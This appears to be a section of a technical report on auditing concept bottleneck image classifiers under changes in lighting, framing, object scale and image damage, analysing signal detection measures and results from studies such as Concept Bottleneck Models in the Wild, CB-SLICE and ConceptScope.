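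CUB's part positions help to sort the crops, but each position is a single point and a part such as a wing covers an area, so the point should lie well inside the crop window. The sorting also has to account for the model's own preprocessing. Many pipelines keep only the central square of a picture, which discards a third of the width of a photograph in the usual 3:2 format and may remove a bird near the edge.

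### Object size with the background fixed

Zooming in makes a bird larger but also crops out some of the background. To change only the bird's size, the auditor can cut it out and paste it back at, say, 100%, 70%, 50% and 35% of its original size. The auditor can also rescale the bird in a rendering program, which will redraw the shadow as well.

A smaller bird has fewer pixels, so a lower score in this test has two possible causes. The model may lack the detail it needs, or it may treat small objects differently even when the detail is there. Shrinking the bird to 35%, enlarging it to its original size and pasting that in helps to separate the two. The re-enlarged bird is as large as the original but has lost about as much detail as the small one. If the small and re-enlarged birds lower the score equally, loss of detail explains the drop. If only the small bird does, the model depends on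 how much of the frame the bird fills.

For concepts that describe the bird's own size, the camera should move back so that the bird and branch shrink together. People still see a medium-sized bird, so the score for "medium size" should stay the same. Shrinking only the bird is the wrong test for these concepts, because a robin at 35% of its size on an unchanged branch looks like a tiny bird, and a model that stops predicting "medium size" may be right.

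A person who is visible in a full-resolution image may be too small to recognise once a model shrinks it. Yee and colleagues placed their figures 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres from a simulated camera, distances they derived from a surveillance standard for how many pixels per metre a human observer needs. At 23 metres the image has 43.8 pixels per metre, so a person 1.7 metres tall is about 74 pixels high. If a model shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 224 pixels wide, that person is only about 9 pixels high.

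### What to record

For each pair of pictures, the test should record the signed change in the logit and whether the thresholded answer flipped. It should count flips from "present" to "absent" separately from flips from "absent" to "present". If ten answers become wrong and ten others become right, accuracy stays the same although twenty answers changed.

A low flip rate may only mean that the scores started far from the threshold. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, give another reason to record score changes as well as flips. They altered generated pictures and counted how many concepts changed in the generator's own representation. This count didn't fully explain when a CBM's class prediction changed, and the size of the change in the CBM's concept scores was a more consistent guide. (They call some of their alterations "geometric", but these are noise in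 the generator's internal code and have nothing to do with framing.)

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang and colleagues ran a clean and a damaged version of every image through the model and averaged the absolute change in each concept's score. This identifies the fragile concepts, which in one of their models were mostly those built from small image crops. The procedure would work just as well for lighting or object scale. Absolute values hide the direction of the change, so the signed average should be reported too. It also helps to measure how much the scores change after a trivial edit, such as shifting the image by two pixels.

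### When there are only ordinary photographs

Without matched pairs, an auditor can still ask whether errors become more common in dark pictures, or with small or truncated birds. Let $B_i$ be the brightness of photograph $i$, $A_i$ the share of the picture inside the bird's box, and $T_i$ a marker for boxes that touch the edge. For one concept, fit

$$\log \frac{P(\text{error}_i)}{1-P(\text{error}_i)} = \alpha_{y_i} + \beta_1 B_i + \beta_2 \log A_i + \beta_3 T_i.$$

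The term $\alpha_{y_i}$ gives each species its own error rate, so the $\beta$ values come from comparing photographs of the same species. Without it, a species that is hard to recognise and lives in dark forests would make darkness appear to increase errors.

Birds with the concept and birds without it need separate fits, because a model that answers "absent" more often in the dark makes more misses but fewer false alarms, and these changes would partly cancel in a single error rate. The labels should describe each photograph rather than the species, and "not visible" cases should be removed.

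Black birds lower the overall brightness of their photographs, whatever the lighting. Measuring brightness only around the bird avoids this but misses backlighting, where the sky is bright and the bird is a silhouette, so it makes sense to record both measures. Some confounding will remain because sex, season and pose can all vary with the light within a species. A strong $\beta$ is a good reason to make matched pairs for that condition, but it can't replace them.

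### A red wing in the dark

In an invented example, an auditor has 200 photographs of birds with red wings, 200 of birds without them, and a darkened copy of each. People can still tell the wing colour in every copy.

| | Normal | Darkened |
|---|---|---|
| Red wings detected | 180 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| False alarms | 20 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 78% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 2.56 | 2.00 |
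| Criterion, $c$ | 0 | 0.75 |

Accuracy fell by 12 points, but the two kinds of error moved in opposite directions. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, explains how. It treats the scores of birds with and without red wings as two bell curves of equal width, with a threshold somewhere along the scale. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the discrimination $d'$. The criterion $c$ is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them, and a positive value means a leaning towards "absent". With $H$ for the share of red wings detected and $F$ for the share of false alarms,

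$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations. In normal light, $z(0.9) = 1.28$ and $z(0.1) = -1.28$, so $d' = 2.56$ and $c = 0$. In the dark, $z(0.6) = 0.25$ and $z(0.04) = -1.75$, so $d' = 2.00$ and $c = 0.75$.

So the model has become both worse at telling the birds apart and more biased towards answering "absent". Either change alone would have reduced accuracy to about 84%. If only discrimination had worsened, to $d' = 2.00$, the model would have detected 168 red wings and raised 32 false alarms. If only the bias had changed, it would have detected 141 and raised 4.

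The shift in $c$ is also much better established than the loss in $d'$. If we treat the 800 results as independent, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 1.00 for the rise in $c$ and from about 0.07 to 1.05 for the fall in $d'$. The pictures are paired, though, so a real audit should resample whole birds to get its intervals. A CBM also supplies the scores themselves, so the auditor can check whether they roughly resemble two equal bell curves.

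A loss of discrimination means the scores contain less usable information about the wing. A shift in the scores seems more likely to reflect a spurious correlation. If red-winged birds appeared mostly in bright photographs during training, the model may have learned to treat darkness as evidence against a red wing.

But a model that never learned such a link can show the same shift. Suppose each logit is a sum of features minus a constant of 1, which the model learned because red wings were rare in training. The features contribute 3 on average for red wings and −1 for other birds, so the average logits are 2 and −2. With a spread of 1.56, this gives $d' = 2.56$ and $c = 0$, as in the normal light above. If darkness halves every feature, the averages become $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ and $-0.5 - 1 = -1.5$, and the spread becomes 0.78. Discrimination is still 2.56, but the criterion has moved to 0.64.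 Misses go up and false alarms go down only because the features shrink while the constant stays the same.

Retraining can distinguish these explanations. Suppose the original training set has 500 birds with red wings, 450 of them in bright pictures, and 500 without, 450 of them in dark pictures. A new training set uses the same pictures of red-winged birds but replaces the others with 450 bright pictures and 50 dark ones, so lighting no longer predicts wing colour. If darkening the test pictures still moves the retrained model's criterion by 0.75, the correlation wasn't the cause, but if the shift disappears, it probably was.

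The new set has only 100 dark pictures where the old one had 500, so the model gets less training on dark pictures in general. A version with 250 pictures in each of the four groups avoids that problem, but it gives the model more dark red wings to learn from. If both versions gave the same result, especially over several training runs, that would be convincing. For label-free and post-hoc CBMs, retraining the concept layer tests only that layer, and the pretrained encoder could still link light with colour.

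Ramos and colleagues varied such a correlation directly, though they used image processing instead of lighting and ordinary encoders instead of CBMs. They classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours among the training pictures. Accuracy usually fell only slightly when all training pictures had a different JPEG quality from the test picture. Some encoders, particularly CLIP-type ones, did much worse when only the training pictures of *wrong* classes shared the test picture's JPEG quality. A test that only changes a condition can therefore miss most of the harm the condition does when it is correlated with the label.

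### What researchers have measured so far

Zhang and colleagues tested CBMs on images with ten kinds of damage. None of these changes the exposure, the colour of the light, the crop or the size of the object, and fog is the closest to a lighting condition. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports how much of a model's set of active concepts stays the same on damaged images from CIFAR-100-C. A label-free CBM did much worse on this measure than the paper's own design. The usual version of CIFAR-100-C includes changes in brightness and contrast, but their separate effects can't be recovered from an average over 15 kinds of damage.

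The synthetic benchmarks of Skirzyński and colleagues come closest to measuring the effect of scale directly. In one benchmark, a model judges whether a Sudoku board is valid, using 27 concepts for whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. The boards have printed and handwritten digits, and the researchers drew each board at 50 pixels per cell and again at 10, where the handwriting is hard to read. The model could hand uncertain boards to a person, as long as it was right on 99% of the ones it kept. The table shows the share of work the model saved, minus any effort the person spent checking concepts.

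| Model | 50 pixels, no checks | 10 pixels, no checks | 50 pixels, up to 3 checks | 10 pixels, up to 3 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8% | 58.8% | 81.9% | 66.6% |
| CEM | 72.5% | 36.4% | 80.5% | 41.6% |
| Probabilistic CBM | 79.5% | 39.6% | 80.3% | 40.5% |
| Energy-based CBM | 53.1% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 54.0% |
| Network without concepts | 2.6% | 4.3% | – | – |

Each concept detector was only a few points less accurate at the lower resolution, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. If each of the 27 concepts had an independent error rate of $\varepsilon$, the share of boards with an error would be $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{27}$. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 1.1% to 2.5% would then raise that share from a quarter to a half, while lowering average concept accuracy by only 1.4 points.

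Still, this test lowers the resolution of the whole picture, and the board fills the frame throughout, so it doesn't test object size in the sense above. The models also seem to have trained at the resolution they were tested on. If so, the result reflects lost information more than a failure to adapt to a new size. The averages are also imprecise, with standard errors of up to 12 points.

The other benchmark consists of 7,680 drawings of robots, with 71 colour schemes and nine body parts that each take one of two forms. A known rule determines which of two types a robot belongs to. Most of the trouble came from one small feature, as the CBM's detector for "has knees" did no better than chance. Before any corrections, the CBM classified 84.5% of robots correctly, compared with 88% for a network without concepts. With all seven concepts corrected, it reached 92.0%.

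Replacing the human corrector with a machine didn't solve the problem. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that corrected the concepts by looking at the picture. The language model was right about 80% of the time on average, but it was also at chance on the knees. Its corrections recovered only 11% of the possible gain, compared with 42% for the expert's. If the evidence for a concept is small, a second vision model may well miss it for the same reason as the first, and this wouldn't show up in its average accuracy.

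The benchmark also shows that correcting concepts can't supply information the concept list doesn't cover. In one version, the list contained six specific foot shapes, but 40% of the test robots had feet of other shapes. For those robots, every foot concept was correctly marked "absent", so the model had no information about their feet. Even with every concept corrected, it classified 77% of them correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. A CBM has a similar problem when a bird's feet are outside the frame.

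The generator lets researchers set the resolution, so they could find the number of pixels at which knees become detectable. Its listed controls don't include light and camera position.

SynDORBench is the closest match for testing lighting, framing and object scale, but it tested vision-language models and an object detector, not CBMs. Yee and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to render one person at a time at three distances, four times of day and 32 camera angles in three outdoor scenes. The models had to answer whether a person was visible. The table averages the results over lighting and camera angle.

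| Model | 5.4 m | 10.8 m | 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language models with 6–8 billion parameters, average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| Smaller vision-language models, average | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 87.8% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 82.0% | 73.2% | 54.9% |
| YOLO11x (object detector) | 73.9% | 65.4% | 50.3% |
| SmolVLM2 256M | 10.0% | 13.5% | 22.7% |

Most models got worse with distance, but by very different amounts, so results for one model are a poor guide to another. The smallest model (last row) seems to improve as the person gets further away, probably because it answered "no" to nearly everything. The correct answer is "no" when people can't make out the figure, which happens more often at a distance, so a model that always answers "no" gains accuracy with distance. One that always answers "yes" loses accuracy without its vision getting any worse.

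The paper also reports macro-F1, which gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight. The text describes this measure as falling with distance too, but for the larger models the average rises from 57.2 to 59.6 between 5.4 and 23 metres. When the proportion of "yes" cases differs between conditions, detections and false alarms can show how much a model's visual perception has worsened, as in the red-wing example, but accuracy alone can't.

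Ramos and colleagues provide some evidence about lighting and cameras, again only for encoders. They masked 95% of each photograph to hide its content, then trained classifiers on the encoder's output. The classifiers predicted exposure, aperture, sensor sensitivity and focal length better than chance. In another test, each encoder had to match a photograph to one of the same scene taken with the other type of camera. Some encoders that did this almost perfectly dropped below 85% when the wrong answers came from the same type of camera as the query. An encoder like CLIP therefore gives a label-free CBM enough information to link a concept to exposure. The paired tests would show whether any CBM does so.

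### Finding conditions nobody thought to test

All of these tests require the auditor to suspect a condition in advance. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, start from a CBM's mistakes instead and look for groups of images that share the same concept failures. Their method takes the validation images that the model has put in the wrong class and looks for concepts that could have been responsible. For concept $i$, with predicted probability $\hat{c}_i$ and predicted class probabilities $\hat{y}$, it computes

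$$T_i = (1-\hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat{y}),$$

where $\hat{y}_{c_i=0}$ is the prediction after setting the concept to "absent" and $D$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The method keeps the concepts with the highest averages in each class. It then groups the images by their logits for these concepts, with a penalty that favours groups whose members share both the true concept values and the predicted ones. Finally, it describes each group by the concepts that would move the most images out of it if someone changed them.

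The formula may understate the effect of concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence, because it weights each change by the model's confidence. If the model is 99% confident in the wrong value, setting the concept to the correct value has a weight of only 0.01, and setting it to the wrong value changes almost nothing because the prediction is already close to that value. Shortcuts can easily produce such confident mistakes. Since the validation images have concept labels, an auditor could instead set each concept to its true value and measure the change.

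Konforti and colleagues tested the method on four datasets where they knew which groups a biased model should get wrong. The table gives results for sequentially trained CBMs. "Top ten" is the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the known group, and "whole group" is the same share for all of the group's images.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | Best other method, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole group | Best other method, whole group |
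|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The method could form groups around these biases because the cues behind them, such as the background in Waterbirds or the colour red in MNIST-Sum, were on the CBM's concept list. Exposure and truncation are rarely on such lists, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs concepts that can describe the failure. An auditor can partly make up for missing concepts by measuring the brightness, box area and truncation of the images in each group and comparing them with other images of the same class.

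One of the groups they discovered is relevant to object scale. It consists of landbirds that the model misclassified as waterbirds, largely because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that label in the dataset are waterbirds and only about 5% are landbirds. The background alone doesn't explain the mistakes, since the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds over water. It is unclear why the model predicted that these birds were medium-sized. They may have filled more of the frame, or the model may have inferred their size from the lake. Moving the camera back while keeping the scene the same would test the first possibility.

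In some groups, the model predicted every important concept correctly but still got the class wrong. Konforti and colleagues trace these errors to combinations that are rare in training, such as pairs of ones that aren't red, which made up 10% of all pairs of ones. The label predictor is at fault in these cases, so no test of concept scores would reveal the problem.

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for biases in a dataset without using a model's mistakes. It trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's outputs for small patches of ImageNet pictures, which gives a long list of visual features. For each class, it then hides the region where a feature appears, or hides everything else, and measures how well CLIP still matches the picture to the class name. Features that matter a lot to the match are "target" features, such as a turtle's shell. The others are context, and a context feature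 that is unusually strong in the class counts as a bias. For example, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. Classes had an average of 2.45 such biases.

They used these features to split the test images of each class into four groups, according to whether the target and bias features were stronger or weaker than the average for that class in training. They then measured the accuracy of 34 ordinary image classifiers, none of them CBMs, on each group. The groups consistently ranked in this order, from most to least accurate:

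1. strong target, strong bias
2. strong target, weak bias
3. weak target, strong bias
4. weak target, weak bias

The same order appeared on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Models that did well on the typical images in the first group also tended to do well on the unusual images in the last group. ConvNeXt-Large had the best average and the best result on the last group.

The drop from the first group to the second looks like reliance on the bias, but object size may also contribute. Choi and Lim calculate a feature's strength by averaging it over all image patches. A turtle that fills half the frame therefore gets a much higher target strength than an equally clear one that fills a twentieth of it, and a close-up leaves little room for a beach. The "weak target" groups probably contain many small turtles, and some of the "weak bias" images are probably close-ups. Splitting each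 group by the area of the object's bounding box would show how much of the accuracy difference comes from scale. For a CBM, one could apply the same split to concept accuracy instead of class accuracy and measure feature strength only on the patches that show the named part.

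## Measuring concept changes under noise, blur and other image damage

Researchers know more about how CBMs respond to damaged images than about how they respond to changes in lighting, framing or scale. Damage is easy to study because a short program can add noise to a whole test set, and each damaged image has a clean original for comparison. The most detailed study so far, *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang et al.), followed images through three CBMs and measured what changed at each step.

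### From the encoder to the class

All three models use the same encoder, CLIP ViT-B/16, which turns an image into an embedding of 512 numbers. A concept layer computes concept scores from the embedding. The model then standardises each score by subtracting the concept's average over clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. A linear label predictor chooses the class from the standardised scores. Training uses only clean images, and the models stay fixed afterwards.

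The three models are a label-free CBM, a post-hoc CBM and DCBM. DCBM cuts training photographs into segments, groups similar segments, and uses a typical crop from each group as a concept. An image scores high on a concept if its embedding is similar to the crop's.

Zhang and colleagues took motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog from a standard benchmark. They added six kinds of damage that imitate faulty sensors or dirty lenses, such as dead pixels, missing rows and a large covered patch. Each kind has five severity levels, and at the highest level the patch covers 30% of the picture. The table gives averages over all ten kinds at the highest level. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

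| Model and dataset | Embedding similarity, clean to damaged | Images whose top concept changes | Rank correlation of all concepts | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 91% | 0.41 | 70% | 27% |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 83% | 0.48 | 75% | 35% |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 0.72 | 82% | 0.48 | 72% | 32% |
| DCBM, CUB | 0.73 | 100% | 0.20 | 76% | 16% |
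| Label-free CBM, CUB | 0.73 | 94% | 0.44 | 75% | 23% |
| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 0.73 | 89% | 0.49 | 78% | 29% |

They conclude that the damage leaves the embedding's direction largely unchanged and mainly reorders the concepts. A reader of the model's explanation would see a different list of reasons, with no warning that the image was too poor to support them.

The figures for the top concept overstate how much the concepts change. A patch covering just 2% of the image changed the label-free CBM's top concept in 48% of ImageNet images, but accuracy fell only from 75.5% to 72%. The model has 4,589 concepts on ImageNet, so several are likely to be nearly tied for the top, and a small disturbance can swap them. The rank correlation is more informative because it uses the whole list. It was 0.48, which indicates a great deal of reordering, though a random shuffle would give about 0.

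### The cockatoo classified as an egret

One photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo shows how a small change in a score can affect the class. DCBM applies a softmax before it standardises, which makes all the scores positive and their sum equal to 1. With 2,048 concepts, the average score is therefore about 0.0005. The top concept for the clean photograph scored 0.00066. After Zhang and colleagues knocked out random pixels at the middle severity, it scored 0.00058. Across clean images, this concept's standard deviation is 0.00003, so the change in standard deviations is

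$$\frac{0.00066 - 0.00058}{0.00003} \approx 2.7.$$

The paper rounds the standardised scores to 4.4 before and 1.6 after, which makes the difference 2.8. A concept's contribution to each class is its standardised score times a weight, so this concept's contribution fell by almost two-thirds. The model now predicted "American egret", another white bird. When the researchers applied motion blur to the same photograph, the order of the concepts changed just as visibly, but the model still predicted the cockatoo.

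The change matters because it is nearly three times as large as the concept's normal variation between images. Zhang and colleagues attribute DCBM's especially strong reordering to dividing by such a small spread, but small numbers alone can't be the reason. If every score were a thousand times larger, the change would be 0.08 and the spread 0.03, and the ratio would still be 2.7.

The softmax makes the problem harder to detect with an automatic alarm that monitors the total or entropy of the scores. The total is always 1, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the scores are distributed, changed by less than 0.001 even at the highest severity.

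### Is a similarity of 0.72 high?

In CLIP, unrelated images don't have a similarity near 0. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, compared 5,000 photographs of everyday scenes with one another using a CLIP vision transformer and found an average similarity of 0.47.

The reason is that all image embeddings have a large part in common. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that the embeddings of a related model, ViT-B/32, surround a point well away from zero. The distance from zero to that point is 0.94 times the typical distance from the point to an embedding. If the individual parts of two unrelated embeddings are perpendicular to each other and to the common part, their expected similarity is

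$$\frac{0.94^2}{0.94^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.47,$$

which agrees with the direct measurement. Other evidence is less exact. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports an average of only about 0.3, also for everyday scenes. Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, studied ViT-B/16 itself and show that similarities between pictures of the same class overlap heavily with those between pictures of different classes. They don't regard this as a defect, since two pictures can have much in common besides their class.

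Let $b$ be the average similarity of unrelated images and $s$ the similarity between a clean image and its damaged copy. If damage leaves the common part alone, the similarity of the individual parts is roughly

$$r = \frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

When $s = 0.72$, $r$ is 0.47 if $b = 0.47$ and 0.60 if $b = 0.3$. In both cases, the part of the embedding that distinguishes one image from another has changed a lot.

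This correction also affects the conclusion about where the damage occurs. In the label-free CBM, a concept's score is a weighted sum $w_k^\top z$ of the embedding $z$. If $m$ is the average clean embedding and $\sigma_k$ the concept's standard deviation, the standardised score is

$$\frac{w_k^\top z - w_k^\top m}{\sigma_k} = \frac{w_k^\top (z-m)}{\sigma_k}.$$

Standardising therefore removes the common part. Because the similarity of 0.72 includes this part and the rank correlation of 0.48 does not, the difference between them may be weak evidence about the concept layer. The table shows corrected results for the label-free CBM on ImageNet at the highest severity, using $b = 0.47$.

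| Damage | Embedding similarity | Corrected similarity | Rank correlation of concepts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large patch | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 54% |
| Regular grid of lost pixels | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 48% |
| Lost rows and columns | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 43% |
| Small spots | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 48% |
| Fog | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 36% |
| JPEG compression | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 34% |
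| Motion blur | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 20% |
| Random lost pixels | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 9% |

The corrected similarities are within 0.06 of the rank correlations for every kind of damage. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the two measures are different and the value of 0.47 comes from other photographs and perhaps another version of CLIP. With $b = 0.3$, about half of the gap between 0.72 and 0.48 would remain. Still, the match suggests that most of the change was already present in the embedding, and that the concept layer passed it on without amplifying it much. Zhang and colleagues could check this easily by subtracting the average clean embedding before computing the similarity.

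The correction doesn't explain everything, since DCBM's rank correlation on CUB was only 0.20, far below those of the other two models, even though all three received the same embeddings.

### What standardising does to the ranking

Standardising can also reorder concepts that would otherwise have stayed in the same order. In a hypothetical example, "animal" has an average score of 0.30 and a spread of 0.01, and "white crest" has an average of 0.20 and a spread of 0.02.

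| | Raw score, clean | Raw score, damaged | Standardised, clean | Standardised, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| White crest | 0.26 | 0.215 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

"Animal" has the higher raw score both times, but the standardised ranking changes. The stability of the raw ranking isn't informative, because "animal" would outscore "white crest" in almost any photograph. The standardised scores show which concepts are unusually strong in this one. Zhang and colleagues don't report raw-score rankings, so we don't know how much of the reordering comes from standardising.

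Standardising the scores can't cause the wrong class predictions. A linear label predictor multiplies each score by a weight and adds a constant, so it could make exactly the same predictions from raw scores by dividing each weight by the corresponding $\sigma_k$ and adjusting the constant.

### A linear classifier on the same embeddings

Leaving out the concepts is another way to locate the damage. Zhang and colleagues did this by training an ordinary linear classifier directly on the embeddings. The columns for damaged images below show averages over all ten kinds of damage at the middle severity.

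| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, damaged | CUB, clean | CUB, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Linear classifier | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |

The linear classifier was more accurate than every CBM on both clean and damaged images. But on ImageNet, its accuracy fell by 23.0 points when images were damaged, slightly more than the 22.3 points that the label-free and post-hoc CBMs each lost. The concept layers in these two CBMs lowered accuracy overall but did not make the models more sensitive to damage.

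On CUB, by contrast, the linear classifier lost 22.3 points, the post-hoc CBM 26.9, the label-free CBM 35.4 and DCBM 40.7. The damaged embeddings evidently still contained information about the species that the CBMs did not use. There is therefore good evidence that the concept layer adds fragility on bird photographs, particularly for DCBM, but little evidence that it does on ImageNet.

### Dropping the fragile concepts

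Some concepts react to damage much more than others. To find them, Zhang and colleagues measured how far each concept's score moves on average:

$$d_k = \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,t,\,v}\ \big|a_k(x_{t,v}) - a_k(x)\big|.$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $x_{t,v}$ is its copy with damage of kind $t$ at severity $v$, and $a_k$ is the score of concept $k$ before any softmax or standardising. The mean is over all images, ten kinds of damage and five severities. In DCBM on ImageNet, $d_k$ was about 0.05 for a typical concept and 0.12 for the most fragile. For the post-hoc CBM on CUB, the researchers divided $d_k$ by the concept's clean standard deviation, because its concepts have no common scale.

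They then removed the concepts with the highest $d_k$ and trained a new label predictor on clean images. They chose how many concepts to keep by comparing accuracy on damaged training images. The table gives the effect on damaged test images at the middle severity, in percentage points. As a control, they also kept the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

| Model and dataset | Concepts kept | Stable concepts kept | Random concepts kept |
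|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | +1.3 | −1.3 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | +0.7 | −0.4 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | +9.5 | −1.7 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 206 of 329 | +3.2 | −1.2 |
| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 84 of 112 | +1.8 | −2.1 |

The random control shows that shortening the concept list doesn't help by itself. Removing the fragile concepts lowered scores on clean images by at most 0.5 points, except for the post-hoc CBM on CUB, which lost 1.6. That model gained only 1.8 points on damaged images, so removing them is hardly worthwhile in its case. The other two models gained most on CUB, where their concept layers had added most to the losses, but even there all three remained well below the linear classifier.

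The label predictor must be retrained after fragile concepts are removed, because it learned its weights for all the concepts together. When Zhang and colleagues neutralised the fragile concepts without retraining, accuracy collapsed. Predictors retrained with one simpler method were 4.4 to 10.6 points worse on damaged ImageNet images even with every concept kept. Using them as the baseline would have made pruning look far better than it is. The researchers therefore used each model's original training recipe, which reproduced the original accuracy when they kept all the concepts.

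Because they had chosen the concepts using the same kinds of damage they tested on, they also tried leaving one kind out, computing $d_k$ from the other nine, and testing on the one they had left out. Averaged over the ten choices, DCBM's accuracy on CUB still rose from 35.1% to 44.1%, and all the other models were also more accurate than their original versions. The test isn't completely independent, because they used all ten kinds to choose how many concepts to keep. A single kind of damage is a poorer guide, since rankings based on one kind had a correlation of only 0.65 to 0.71 with the average ranking.

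### Fragile concepts from small crops

Because DCBM's concepts are pictures, one can see that the fragile ones are mostly small, thin crops with little detail, while the stable ones tend to be large, sharp crops of whole objects. CLIP resizes the short side of every picture to 224 pixels, so it has to enlarge the crops behind about half of DCBM's ImageNet concepts.

Low resolution increases fragility. Zhang and colleagues shrank the crops behind stable concepts to 16 pixels on the short side and recomputed their embeddings. The median $d_k$ rose from 0.044 to 0.106, whereas recomputing the embeddings without shrinking the crops had almost no effect. But resolution isn't the only factor. With 200 concepts, keeping those with the lowest $d_k$ was 4.7 points better than a random choice, while keeping those with the largest crops was only 2.5 points better.

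These results are about the size of the crops that define the concepts, so they don't measure robustness to the size of objects in test images. They do raise the possibility that the embedding of an enlarged crop reflects blur as well as the object part it shows. If so, any blurry photograph would score higher on that concept. The formula for $d_k$ can't show that scores rose because it discards the direction of each change. An auditor could test for the effect by blurring clean photographs that don't contain the object part and checking whether the score rises.

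### Concept stability in a hyperbolic model

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* tries to make the concepts themselves more stable by changing how the model decides that a concept is present. It places images and concepts in a curved (hyperbolic) space and gives each concept a cone. General concepts such as "animal" have wide cones, and specific ones have narrow cones. The score is

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right),$$

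where $\phi_i$ is the angle between the image and the axis of the concept's cone, $\omega_i$ is half the cone's opening angle, and $\eta$ sets how far outside the cone an image may lie and still count. Most scores are exactly zero, so each image has a definite set of active concepts.

To measure stability, the researchers compared the active sets for a clean image and its damaged copy from CIFAR-100-C. They divided the number of concepts in both sets by the number in at least one. At the lowest severity, this overlap fell as low as 0.3 for a label-free CBM under noise. The hyperbolic model's overlap at this severity was about 0.3 higher on average over all kinds of damage, and its average stayed above 0.7 even at the highest severity. For sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.3 means they share 46% of their concepts, and an overlap of 0.7 means they share 82%. The hyperbolic model was also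 more accurate on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage.

The researchers matched the average number of active concepts in the two models, because larger sets overlap more by chance. However, they compared a hyperbolic encoder with an ordinary CLIP encoder, so the advantage may come from the encoder and not from the cones. Both methods used the same encoder in another test, where the cones at least roughly doubled how consistently a model that detects "school" also detects "building". There is no same-encoder comparison for image damage.

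The overlap also needs a baseline, just as the similarity of embeddings does. Suppose every image activates 60 concepts, 40 of which are general enough to be active in nearly every image. Two unrelated images would then have an overlap of at least $40/80 = 0.5$. The researchers removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts, which should reduce this effect. Reporting the overlap between unrelated clean images would show how much of the effect remains.

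### Why fragility is not proof of a spurious correlation

A concept score that depends on the right evidence should change when damage hides that evidence. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's image representations, omits the highest severity of ImageNet-C, a damaged version of ImageNet, because the damage often obscures the object. Zhang and colleagues set their severities with measures of pixel similarity and did not ask people whether the concepts were still visible. Some of the changes they measured at the highest severity may therefore be correct responses to missing evidence, so the lower severities are more useful for judging a model.

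A concept score can be very stable even when it depends on the wrong cue. For example, one detector for "webbed feet" might respond to the feet and another to a lake. Motion blur that wipes out the feet but leaves a large blue area would lower the first detector's score and hardly change the second's. Selecting the more stable detector by $d_k$ would then discard the one that uses the feet and keep the one that uses the lake. Before dropping a fragile concept, an auditor should check that its stable competitors depend on the right part of the image.

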